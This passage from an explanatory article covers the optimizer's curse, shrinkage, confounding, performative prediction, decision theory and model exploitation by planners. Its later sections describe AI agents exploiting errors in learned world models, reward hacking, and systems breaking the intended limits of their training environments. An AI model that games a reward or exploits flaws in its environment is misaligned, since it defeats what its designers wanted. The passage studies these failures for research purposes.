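The standard check is to choose the plan using one sample and score it on another. The errors in the second sample did not influence the choice, so the new score is unbiased. Kleywegt and Shapiro point out that scoring one plan usually takes much less computation than finding the best one, so the second sample can be much larger than the first.

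The planner can also estimate how much better another plan might be. It solves the problem on several independent samples and averages the winning plans' scores. Those scores are too high on average, so their average is an upper limit on the best achievable value, apart from sampling error. For a farmer using samples of three years, this limit averages $111,076. By testing her plan on new scenarios, she would estimate its true value at about $107,149 and could conclude that no other plan would earn more than about $3,927 extra, while the best plan would actually earn $1,241 extra.

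The check has limits. If the farmer scores twenty plans on the second sample and picks the best, she has optimised against that sample too, and needs a third to estimate the winner's value. In the example with the rare disaster, a second sample of 100 scenarios would usually miss the disaster too, and A would again score 1. The score is unbiased only on average across many such checks. New scenarios from the same model also share its systematic errors, which a later section covers.

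New samples are often harder to get in the real world than in a simulation. A company that tests two versions of a web page on a fixed number of visitors could use half of them to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value, but then it would pick the winner less reliably. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections on simulated experiments and found that none was best for every purpose. To pick the better version, they recommend taking the one with the higher average over all the data. When the versions differed greatly, that uncorrected average was also the best prediction of how well the winner would do. When they were similar, it was better to split the data in half, use each half to estimate the value of the winner picked from the other half, and average the two estimates.

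### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to adjust each estimate before choosing. It requires a prior, which describes what the decision-maker would believe about an option's value before seeing the estimate. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, and the errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives

adjusted estimate = α · estimate + (1 − α) · prior mean

α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

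where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the error. An accurate estimate has an α near 1 and hardly changes. A noisy one has an α near 0 and moves most of the way to the prior mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

In titotal's model the prior mean is 0 and τ is 100. Suppose one charity has an estimate of 250 with σ = 50, and another has an estimate of 450 with σ = 200.

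- For the first charity, α = 10,000/12,500 = 0.8, so the adjusted estimate is 200.
- For the second, α = 10,000/50,000 = 0.2, so the adjusted estimate is 90.

The donor should choose the first charity, even though the second initially looked much better. In titotal's simulations, shrinkage led to choosing a charity from the more reliable half 90% of the time, and saved more lives on average than either ignoring the noisy half or trusting the raw estimates.

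If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the disappointment because each adjusted estimate is the average true value of all the options that would produce the same evidence. This still holds for the option the decision-maker picks after seeing the estimates. Shrinkage also improves choices, because the option with the highest adjusted estimate has the highest expected value given the evidence. No other rule that uses the same evidence can do better on average than picking that option.

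If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, they have the same α, so shrinkage keeps them in the same order and lowers only the value expected from the winner. When titotal gave all 30 charities errors with a standard deviation of 50, the highest estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. Shrinkage corrected this without changing which charity came first. Shrinkage can still change the decision when there is a well-understood alternative. A donor who can reliably save 220 lives elsewhere should do that instead of backing a charity whose estimate shrinks from 250 to 200.

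The same formula shows that a wide search can be worthwhile despite the curse. In the model with σ = 50, the highest of 10 estimates averages about 172, and the winner's true value averages about 138. With 1,000 charities, the figures are 362 and 290. The wider search roughly doubles the disappointment, from 34 to 72, but it also roughly doubles the number of lives saved.

### Where the prior comes from

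One objection is that the prior may be unknown. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, questions where the probabilities would come from and suggests info-gap methods instead. titotal lists further difficulties. Evaluators see only estimates of a charity's effect, never the true effect. Errors may be correlated, in which case a correction that assumes independence goes too far. The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. The curse is worse if very large errors are more common than the curve implies, and milder if a few charities are in fact extraordinarily good.

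With many comparable options, analysts can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If the standard deviation is 112 for the estimates and is known to be 50 for the errors, the variance of the true values is about 12,500 − 2,500 = 10,000, so τ is about 100. Berman and colleagues warn that this is unreliable with only a few options, and that shrinking towards the group average can undervalue an option that really is far better than the rest. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe a version developed at Meta that adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, to make the method less sensitive to a wrong prior. It reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and on Meta's own experiments.

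An imperfect prior can still help. Suppose all 30 charities have errors with a standard deviation of 200. The highest estimate then averages about 457, but the charity with that estimate saves only about 91 lives on average. A donor who wrongly believes that τ is 200 instead of 100 will use an α of 0.5 and expect about 228. That is still far too high, but much closer than 457. A donor who uses the raw estimate is also making an assumption, because this sets α to 1, which is right only if the estimate is exact or the true values could be almost anything.

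This argument is weaker when the options differ in kind, because a wrong prior can then change the choice as well as the expectation. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, partly because of these difficulties and partly because it believes its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem. But it does make some adjustments with a similar effect. For deworming programmes, where the evidence of higher incomes comes mostly from one experiment, it multiplies the estimated benefit by 0.13. titotal thinks adding a full correction to this would count the same doubt twice, but isn't convinced that scrutiny alone is enough when some estimates remain much less certain than others.

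### Settling for good enough

Accepting the first option that seems good enough, instead of the highest-scoring one, creates a similar bias. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) defines it as the overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold. An option is more likely to pass the threshold if its estimate is too high.

Suppose again that every option is worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Someone who accepts the first estimate above 1 will look at about six options on average, and the accepted estimate will average 1.53, almost the same as the disappointment from choosing the best of ten. With a threshold of 2, the average rises to 2.37. Shrinkage works here too, because with the right prior the adjusted estimates are correct on average for any rule that chooses based on the estimates.

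Companies run into this bias when they launch every feature whose test shows a statistically significant improvement. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the design of experiments, cites work by Lee and Shen on how adding up the estimated gains from only the significant tests can inflate the total. A planner who keeps revising a strategy until it succeeds in 90% of a fixed set of simulated futures should likewise expect the strategy to succeed less often in a new set.

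## When acting changes what the forecast described

A simulator can forecast accurately and still be unsuitable for choosing an action. Suppose the walker with the umbrella builds a model from a diary of past walks. The walker usually took the umbrella when the sky looked threatening, so it rained on most of those days. If the walker now asks the model for futures that begin with taking the umbrella, most of them will be wet. That forecast is useful to a neighbour who sees the walker set off with an umbrella, but not to the walker deciding whether to take it, because taking an umbrella doesn't make it rain.

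A model fitted to past data describes what usually happened when people took an action, but someone choosing an action needs to know what will happen if they take it. These can differ when the people in the data had reasons for acting as they did, and when other people respond to the choice or to the forecast.

### A treatment that looks harmful

In this invented example, a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half with a mild form of an illness and half with a severe form. Its doctors gave a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

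| Patients who recovered | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 450 of 900 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

The treatment raises the recovery rate in both groups, but in the bottom row it appears to lower the rate sharply. Severity is a confounder because it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

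If the hospital treated everyone, half of the treated patients would be severe cases, instead of the 90% in the records. Writing do(treat) for setting the treatment regardless of severity, the two recovery rates are

P(recovery | treated) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.545

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

The same calculation for treating nobody gives 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. Treating everyone would therefore raise the recovery rate from 65% to 72.5%.

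A simulator can correctly predict the effect of the treatment by drawing each patient's severity from the whole population, then setting the treatment, then simulating the outcome. If the records don't include severity, a model fitted to them will predict a 54.5% recovery rate for treated patients, and more records would make that figure more precise without correcting it. The hospital could instead assign the treatment at random, so that it doesn't depend on severity.

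Averaging over severity in this way is correct because severity comes before the treatment. Suppose the records also include each patient's temperature on the following day, and the treatment works entirely by lowering fever. Averaging over temperature in the same way would make the treatment look useless. The data alone may not show whether the treatment affects a variable, so the analyst has to know something about what causes what.

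### Models that take their own actions as evidence

Sequence models, which predict actions and observations as one series, can make this mistake about their own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert knew, learns that opening a box always leads to a prize. When the model has to act, it picks a box at random, predicts a prize with certainty, and finds a frog half the time.

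The prediction is correct for the expert, whose choice reveals where the prize is. The model's own choice reveals nothing, so the right prediction is

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the model's error a self-delusion. It can get worse over time, as in their example with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the expert plays machine 3, the odds that it is the best machine rather than any particular one of the others go up by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then doesn't pay out, the odds fall to a third, because the best machine fails 25% of the time and the others 75%. A model that chose machine 3 itself should apply only the factor of 1/3. If it applies both factors, the odds it assigns to machine 3 double every time it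 plays that machine and loses.

Such a model settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of them, it played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only 5 times. In three further runs, the model learned only from the payouts and not from its own choices, and it found the best machine each time.

Language models can make the same error with text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat it with more confidence.

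In principle, the remedy is to treat the model's past actions as interventions and everything else as evidence. A trained network has no setting for this, so Ortega and colleagues propose training it to do so. The model chooses an action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done in the same position. The training rewards the model for predicting the expert's action, but the episode continues from the model's own action. The expert must therefore be available during training. With recordings alone, the model may choose differently from the recorded expert, and the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues leave that case open. They also note that the error may be negligible when the observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

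Douglas and colleagues retrained a model on its own attempts at a game. The game is a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five have a new random setting each time, which only the expert knows. After training on expert play, the model predicted that the padlock would open once it had flipped the switches. Retraining on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, made its predictions more accurate, and a measure of this delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still found the code about as often, 17% of the time compared with 16% before.

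A model can also be wrong about its own future actions. In another game from the same paper, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although it would have played perfectly after a diamond. Retraining the model on its own wins helps here too, because every game it starts with a diamond now ends in a win. Over three rounds of retraining, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

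### Forecasts that change their own subject

Even a model that represents causes correctly can make wrong forecasts if people act on them. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two roads. The first takes 20 minutes when empty and one minute longer for every 40 drivers on it, while the second always takes 30 minutes. If a navigation service forecasts 20 and 30 minutes, every driver takes the first road and the trip takes 45 minutes. If the service bases each day's forecast on the previous day's times, everyone takes the second road the next day, the first is empty again, and the forecasts alternate indefinitely. They would come true only if the service forecast 30 minutes for both roads and exactly 400 drivers took the first.

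*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls forecasts performative if they influence what they predict. One of its examples is a bank that charges borrowers more if it thinks they are likely to default, where the higher charge makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two aims a forecaster might have. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes when forecast θ is used.

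- A forecast is stable if, given the outcomes it leads to, no other forecast would have fitted them better. In symbols, θ minimises the expected loss on D(θ) when D(θ) is held fixed.
- A forecast is optimal if its expected loss on the outcomes it leads to is the lowest that any forecast achieves on its own outcomes. Here D(θ) changes along with θ.

Suppose that when the bank forecasts a default probability f for a group of borrowers, the actual probability becomes

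p = 0.6 + 0.2f

The stable forecast is 0.75, because it leads to a default rate of 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.75. If the bank starts at 0.5 and keeps replacing its forecast with the default rate it observes, it will get 0.70, 0.74, 0.748 and so on, approaching 0.75.

Suppose the loss is the squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. Its expected value is (p − f)² + p(1 − p), which is 0.1875 for the stable forecast. The lowest possible value is 0.1833, at a forecast of about 0.833. That forecast is too high, since it leads to a default rate of only 0.767, but its expected error is lower because the exaggeration pushes more borrowers into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The forecast is optimal only for the bank's forecasting error, and the borrowers are worse off. A bank that cared about defaults would need to include them in the loss.

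Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable loss functions, retraining converges to a stable forecast if the outcomes aren't too sensitive to the forecast. The drivers' response is too sensitive to meet this condition, because they all take whichever road is forecast to be a minute faster. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the stable forecast is also close to the optimal one.

But retraining can also converge to the worst possible forecast, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out. This happens to the bank if p = 0.2 + 0.6f. Retraining then converges to a forecast of 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. Any other forecast would have a smaller error, and a forecast of either 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.2.

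A bank can check that a forecast is stable by using it and seeing whether retraining changes it. Checking that it is optimal is much harder. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that this requires comparing the results of every possible forecast, including those nobody has tried. The bank's past data can't supply those results without experiments or a model of how borrowers respond.

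Accuracy is therefore a poor test of a performative forecast. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and later appears wrong. But *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can influence outcomes and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from them.

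### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem decades earlier, in the large models that governments used to compare policies. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such models were unsuitable for this because their equations summarised how people had behaved under past policies, and people would behave differently under new ones.

The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and one point lower for each point of unexpected inflation. For years the central bank has aimed for 2% inflation and people have expected 2%, though the actual figure has varied. An economist who fits a line to those years will find

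unemployment = 7 − inflation

and a simulation with this equation will show that 4% inflation reduces unemployment to 3%. If the government adopts 4% as its policy, this may work for a while. But people will come to expect 4%, and unemployment will return to 5% with inflation twice as high as before. The equation fitted the past perfectly, because expectations had never changed.

A better simulation has to model how expectations respond to the policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a way to do this with existing models, by assuming that people form expectations rationally, and uses it to compare different rates of money growth. The results depend on that assumption. If people are slow to notice the new policy, unemployment will stay low longer than the simulation shows.

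### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers agree that the hospital should not judge its treatment by the bottom row of the table, but they disagree about cases in which the agent's choice really is evidence about something the choice can't affect. Evidential decision theory scores an act by what it indicates about the world, and causal decision theory scores it by what it causes.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two theories so that they differ in a single term. If s is a hidden state of the world, a is the act and e is the outcome, then

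evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

where each sum runs over all the hidden states. These are the same two formulas as in the hospital example, but the probabilities are now the agent's own beliefs. A hospital that decides to treat everyone knows that this decision says nothing about how ill the next patient is. For the hospital, P(severe | treat) is therefore the same as P(severe), and both theories recommend the treatment.

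They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
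| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. An evidential agent simulates each act in the worlds it is probably in, given that it takes that act. In 1,000 simulated futures that begin with taking one box, the closed box is full in about 990, so the average payoff is $990,000. In 1,000 that begin with taking both, the closed box is full in about 10 and the average payoff is $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

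A causal agent simulates both acts with the same contents in the closed box, just as the walker should simulate both actions in the same weather. If the box is full with probability q, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent takes both. More simulation can't settle which agent is right, because the two agree about every cell in the table and about how reliable the predictor is.

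The best argument for taking both boxes is that the money is either already in the closed box or it isn't. A friend who could see inside that box would advise taking both, whatever it contained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the principle that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so foreseeably end up with more money. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis replies on behalf of those who take both that they never had a chance to get the million, since their closed boxes were already empty when they chose, and that the predictor had reserved its riches for irrational people. Lewis admits that this won't persuade the other side and calls the result a standoff, since on the evidential view a choice is rational if the agent can expect a large enough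 reward to accompany it.

Other cases make the evidential theory look worse. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes people want to stroke cats. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, but it is evidence of being infected, so the evidential theory seems to imply that people shouldn't do it. Its defenders reply that once an agent notices its own urge to stroke the kitten, doing so gives it no further evidence of infection, just as a doctor's choice of treatment gives no further evidence of how ill a patient is once the severity is known. Critics answer that agents don't always know their own motives that well.

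Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that this defence doesn't cover every case. In their example, an investor has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. An honest researcher who can predict the investor perfectly, and knows whether there is a scandal, asks for $100 million in only two situations: there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. An evidential investor who receives the request pays, because paying indicates that there is no scandal. The evidential investor therefore loses about $100 million on average, while one who always refuses loses only $0.6 million.

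Causal theorists can also accept part of the argument for taking one box. If an agent can commit itself before the prediction, the commitment affects what goes into the box, so causal theory recommends committing to take one. The dispute is about an agent that faces the boxes without having made that commitment. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

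The theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these amounts, the evidential agent takes one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Lewis suggested in *Prisoners Dilemma* (1979) that one could predict a person's choice without any mysterious ability, by putting a replica of them in the same situation. A replica of a computer program is just a copy of it.

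*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers two copies of an AI agent that must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. A causal agent therefore refuses to cooperate, while an evidential agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. The paper bases its theoretical agents on evidential reasoning, partly for this reason and partly because current world models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. The second reason is convenience, which doesn't make a model's conditional probabilities the right ones for the agent using it. A model trained on the expert with the two boxes would still predict a prize every time, and even an evidential agent should reject that prediction if it knew it was guessing.

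## How optimisation exploits the errors of a simulator

Even if a simulator handles causes correctly and nobody reacts to its forecasts, it will be wrong about some actions. A planner that searches hard for a good result tends to choose a policy because one of these errors makes the policy look better than it is. This is called model exploitation.

### A gap in the map

Suppose a warehouse robot plans its routes with a map that leaves out a section of wall. One in a thousand possible routes goes through the missing section. Such a route takes 5 minutes in simulation but 40 minutes in reality, because the robot reaches the wall and has to turn back. The simulated times for all other routes are correct and spread evenly from 12 to 32 minutes. The planner draws some routes at random, simulates them and picks the fastest.

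| Routes compared | Chance of picking a route through the wall | Average simulated time (minutes) | Average actual time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 11.5 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.6 | 29.7 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 5.0 | 40.0 |

Some searching helps, and the robot does best when it compares about 25 routes, averaging 13.4 minutes. Beyond that, the simulated time keeps falling but the actual time rises.

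The map's average error on randomly chosen routes is only about two seconds, so someone who tested it that way would probably approve it. But the planner doesn't choose routes at random, and it responds differently to errors that make a route look worse than to errors that make it look better. If the map showed a wall that didn't exist, the planner would avoid the routes it seemed to block and lose almost nothing.

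The usual check for the optimizer's curse is to run the chosen plan in fresh simulations, which can show that it won because of a lucky sample. This check can't detect a wall that is missing from the simulator, because the simulated robot drives through the wall's location every time.

A model learned from records is also limited by what those records contain. People who know the building don't drive into walls, so their recorded trips contain no collisions. A model could predict every recorded trip perfectly and still have no basis for predicting what happens at the wall. Average accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the plans that an optimiser will choose.

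### Controllers evolved in simulation

Roboticists knew this problem well by the 1990s, when some of them were evolving robot controllers. To evolve a controller, a computer generates many candidates, tests each one, keeps the best and varies them, then repeats the process over many generations. Testing every candidate on a physical robot is slow, so researchers ran the tests in simulation and found that a controller could do well there and fail on the robot.

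Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested whether a careful simulation could avoid this. They simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, using measurements from the real machine. Controllers evolved with realistic random noise in the simulation behaved almost the same on the robot as in simulation. A later paper, *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, reports that studies of added noise confirmed the expectation that a closer match to real conditions works better. Noise helps because a controller may come to rely on a simulated sensor giving exactly the same reading each time. If the readings vary, that controller scores badly and is not selected.

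According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026), researchers had written about "model bias" and "compounding error" for years, but "model exploitation" became an established term only after two papers from 2018 and 2019. The 2018 paper gave the best-known example.

### The agent that put out fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to play a game inside its own world model. In the real game, based on the shooter Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

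Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random. One network learned from these recordings to compress each image into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list and whether the player would die. Together these networks made a playable imitation of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then used evolution to train a small controller only in the imitation.

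In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the agent could move in a way that made the fireball disappear. This worked only in the learned game. The world model didn't keep track of the number of monsters, so it's not surprising that odd movements could disturb its predictions. The controller could also read the world model's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

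They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the world model draws the next moment from its predictions. The table shows how many steps agents trained at each temperature survived on average.

| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random player | – | 210 |

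At the two lowest temperatures, the agents were almost perfect in the learned game and no better than a random player in the real one. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the world model allows for several possibilities at each moment, such as a monster shooting or holding its fire. At a temperature of 0.1 it almost always produces the likeliest one, and the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does. The agents could do well without a clever trick because their training world had no fireballs. Training at this temperature carries the danger of planning for the most likely future, and repeats it at every step.

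At higher temperatures the monsters do shoot, and their fireballs move less predictably than in the real game. This makes it harder to find tricks that depend on the network's exact behaviour, so the agent has to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent survived longer in the real game than in the learned one. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the agent learned less. Scores varied widely from game to game (the standard deviation at 1.15 was 556 steps), so the evidence that the lowest temperatures fail is stronger than the evidence for which temperature is best.

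*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, including cases where a system broke the intended limits of its training environment. The accounts come from many branches of machine learning, but they were chosen for being surprising, so they can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### How errors grow with the horizon

A model's small errors at each step can compound into large errors over a long simulated future. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's persistent challenges.

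The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how large the total error can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it for rewards between 0 and 1. In slightly different notation, every policy satisfies

|V − V̂| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

- V is the policy's true expected return, and V̂ is its expected return in the model.
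- γ is the discount factor from the Bellman equation, which gives later rewards less weight.
- ρ is the model's largest error in predicting a reward.
- δ is the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. If a grasp really succeeds 80% of the time and the model has 81%, this share is 0.01.

The quantity h = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon. If a task had a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step, it would last h steps on average. When the model predicts rewards correctly, the limit becomes δh(h − 1), which grows roughly with the square of the horizon. With a longer horizon, the simulated future has more chances to diverge from the real one, and more reward is still to come when it does.

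For large horizons the original lemma is far too pessimistic, because it keeps adding errors even after the two futures have nothing left in common. Lobel and Parr track how much they still share. After t steps, the simulated and real distributions of states overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. The expected reward at that step can therefore be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Weighting these errors by γᵗ and adding them up gives the limit

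B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

The table compares the two limits for δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr also prove that no smaller limit holds in general. In their example, an agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the model it has a probability δ at each step of moving to a state with no reward.

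If a model misestimates the value of any policy by at most B, the policy that scores best in the model is worth at most 2B less in reality than the truly best policy. The model can undervalue the truly best policy by up to B and overvalue the chosen one by up to B, and the chosen policy scores at least as high in the model.

This guarantee can be weak because δ is the model's largest error rather than its average error. Where the wall is missing from the warehouse map, the map assigns all the probability to driving through, which never happens, so δ is 1. The limit is then h − 1, almost the entire possible return, even though the map is right about 999 routes in 1,000.

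### When the model reverses a ranking

The simulation lemma concerns the size of errors, but a planner can choose well with inaccurate returns as long as they put the policies in the right order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore define exploitation by order. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

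J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, reality and the model rank the two policies in opposite orders.

The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it has three conditions.

- The set of policies contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.
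- Policies differ in their returns, both in reality and in the model.
- The model does not rank all the policies exactly as reality does.

Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best. It also applies to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

The theorem shows that if a model's ranking of such a set of policies differs at all from the real ranking, the model reverses some pair. This is more than a tautology, because it rules out a model that errs only by giving equal returns to policies whose real returns differ.

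The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose that raising one action probability by 0.01 adds 3 to the real return and 2 to the return in the model, and that raising another by 0.01 adds 1 to both. Now raise the first by 0.02 and lower the second by 0.05. The real return changes by 6 − 5 = 1, and the return in the model changes by 4 − 5 = −1, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair. Such a combination exists unless every change's effect on the return in the model is the same positive multiple of its effect on the real return. If that is true throughout even a small region of policies, the model ranks every policy correctly, because a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and agreement between such functions in a small region extends to the whole space.

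An imperfect model can rank policies correctly, at least within a limited set. In one of the paper's examples, each transition in the model has a 30% chance of being replaced by a jump to a random state, yet the model still ranks the policies correctly when they differ only in a single probability.

### The relation to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want, because the reward function doesn't fully capture their aims. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 by the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two models. It differs from model exploitation, where the error is in the agent's model of the world rather than in its goal.

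Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking, by constructing a reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the real world. Not every case of reward hacking can be turned into model exploitation, however. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it presses the left button. Rewarding the right button instead would reverse the ranking of "always left" and "always right", but no error about what the buttons do to the world could reverse it, because pressing left is rewarded in every state.

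The two problems also differ when the planner has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect reward function that is still informative and doesn't reverse the order of any two policies on the list. There is no such guarantee for models. The paper's counterexample is harmless, because every possible model ranks its three policies correctly and so there is no imperfect ranking to find. It is still unknown whether a useful general condition exists for finite lists.

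### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if one policy is better by more than ε in reality and the other is better by more than ε in the model. For such a pair, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them is greater than ε. If Lobel and Parr's limit B is no more than ε, this can't happen. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon:

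H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Rewards are again between 0 and 1, and we assume the model predicts them correctly. If the effective horizon is at most H, no reversal is larger than ε, whatever set of policies the planner uses.

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the safe horizon is

(2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps

With an error of 0.0001, it is

(2 + √40,000)/2 = 101 steps

So a model a hundred times more accurate allows a horizon only about nine times as long. The paper's rougher rule, √(ε/δ), gives horizons of 10 and 100.

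Another of the paper's examples shows that the formula can't be improved in general. An agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. One button keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance of moving it to a state that gives no reward from then on. The model swaps the two buttons. With an effective horizon of 11, the return is 11 from always pressing the safe button and 10 from always pressing the risky one. The model swaps these values, so the reversal is exactly as large as the tolerance. With a horizon of 101, the returns are 101 and 50.5.

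The formula contains a square root partly because the tolerance is fixed. A loss of 1 is 9% of the highest possible return over 11 steps, but 1% over 101. If the tolerance for reversals is instead a tenth of the highest possible return, the limit becomes h = 1 + 1/(9δ). This is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and 1,112 for 0.0001.

None of this proves that a planner will choose badly. Beyond the safe horizon, a large reversal is possible but not certain, and the theorem without a tolerance does not establish how large a reversal will be. The planner may also never choose either policy in a reversed pair. For example, if the true order is A, B, C and the model's order is A, C, B, the planner still picks A. Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that small, rare reversals matter much for safety. Experiments are needed to find out how often planners encounter harmful reversals.

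### Missed grasps and motionless blocks

Two robotics papers from 2026 examined plans that failed. In both, a physics simulator stood in for the real world, and the world model was a neural network trained to predict the simulator's behaviour.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner called RP1 for several tasks, including one where a robot arm picks up a cube and moves it to a goal. RP1 learned to improve its plans by practising with a fixed world model. With the better of two world models, it succeeded in 92.7% of the shorter cube trials, though an arm that did nothing would have succeeded in 56%.

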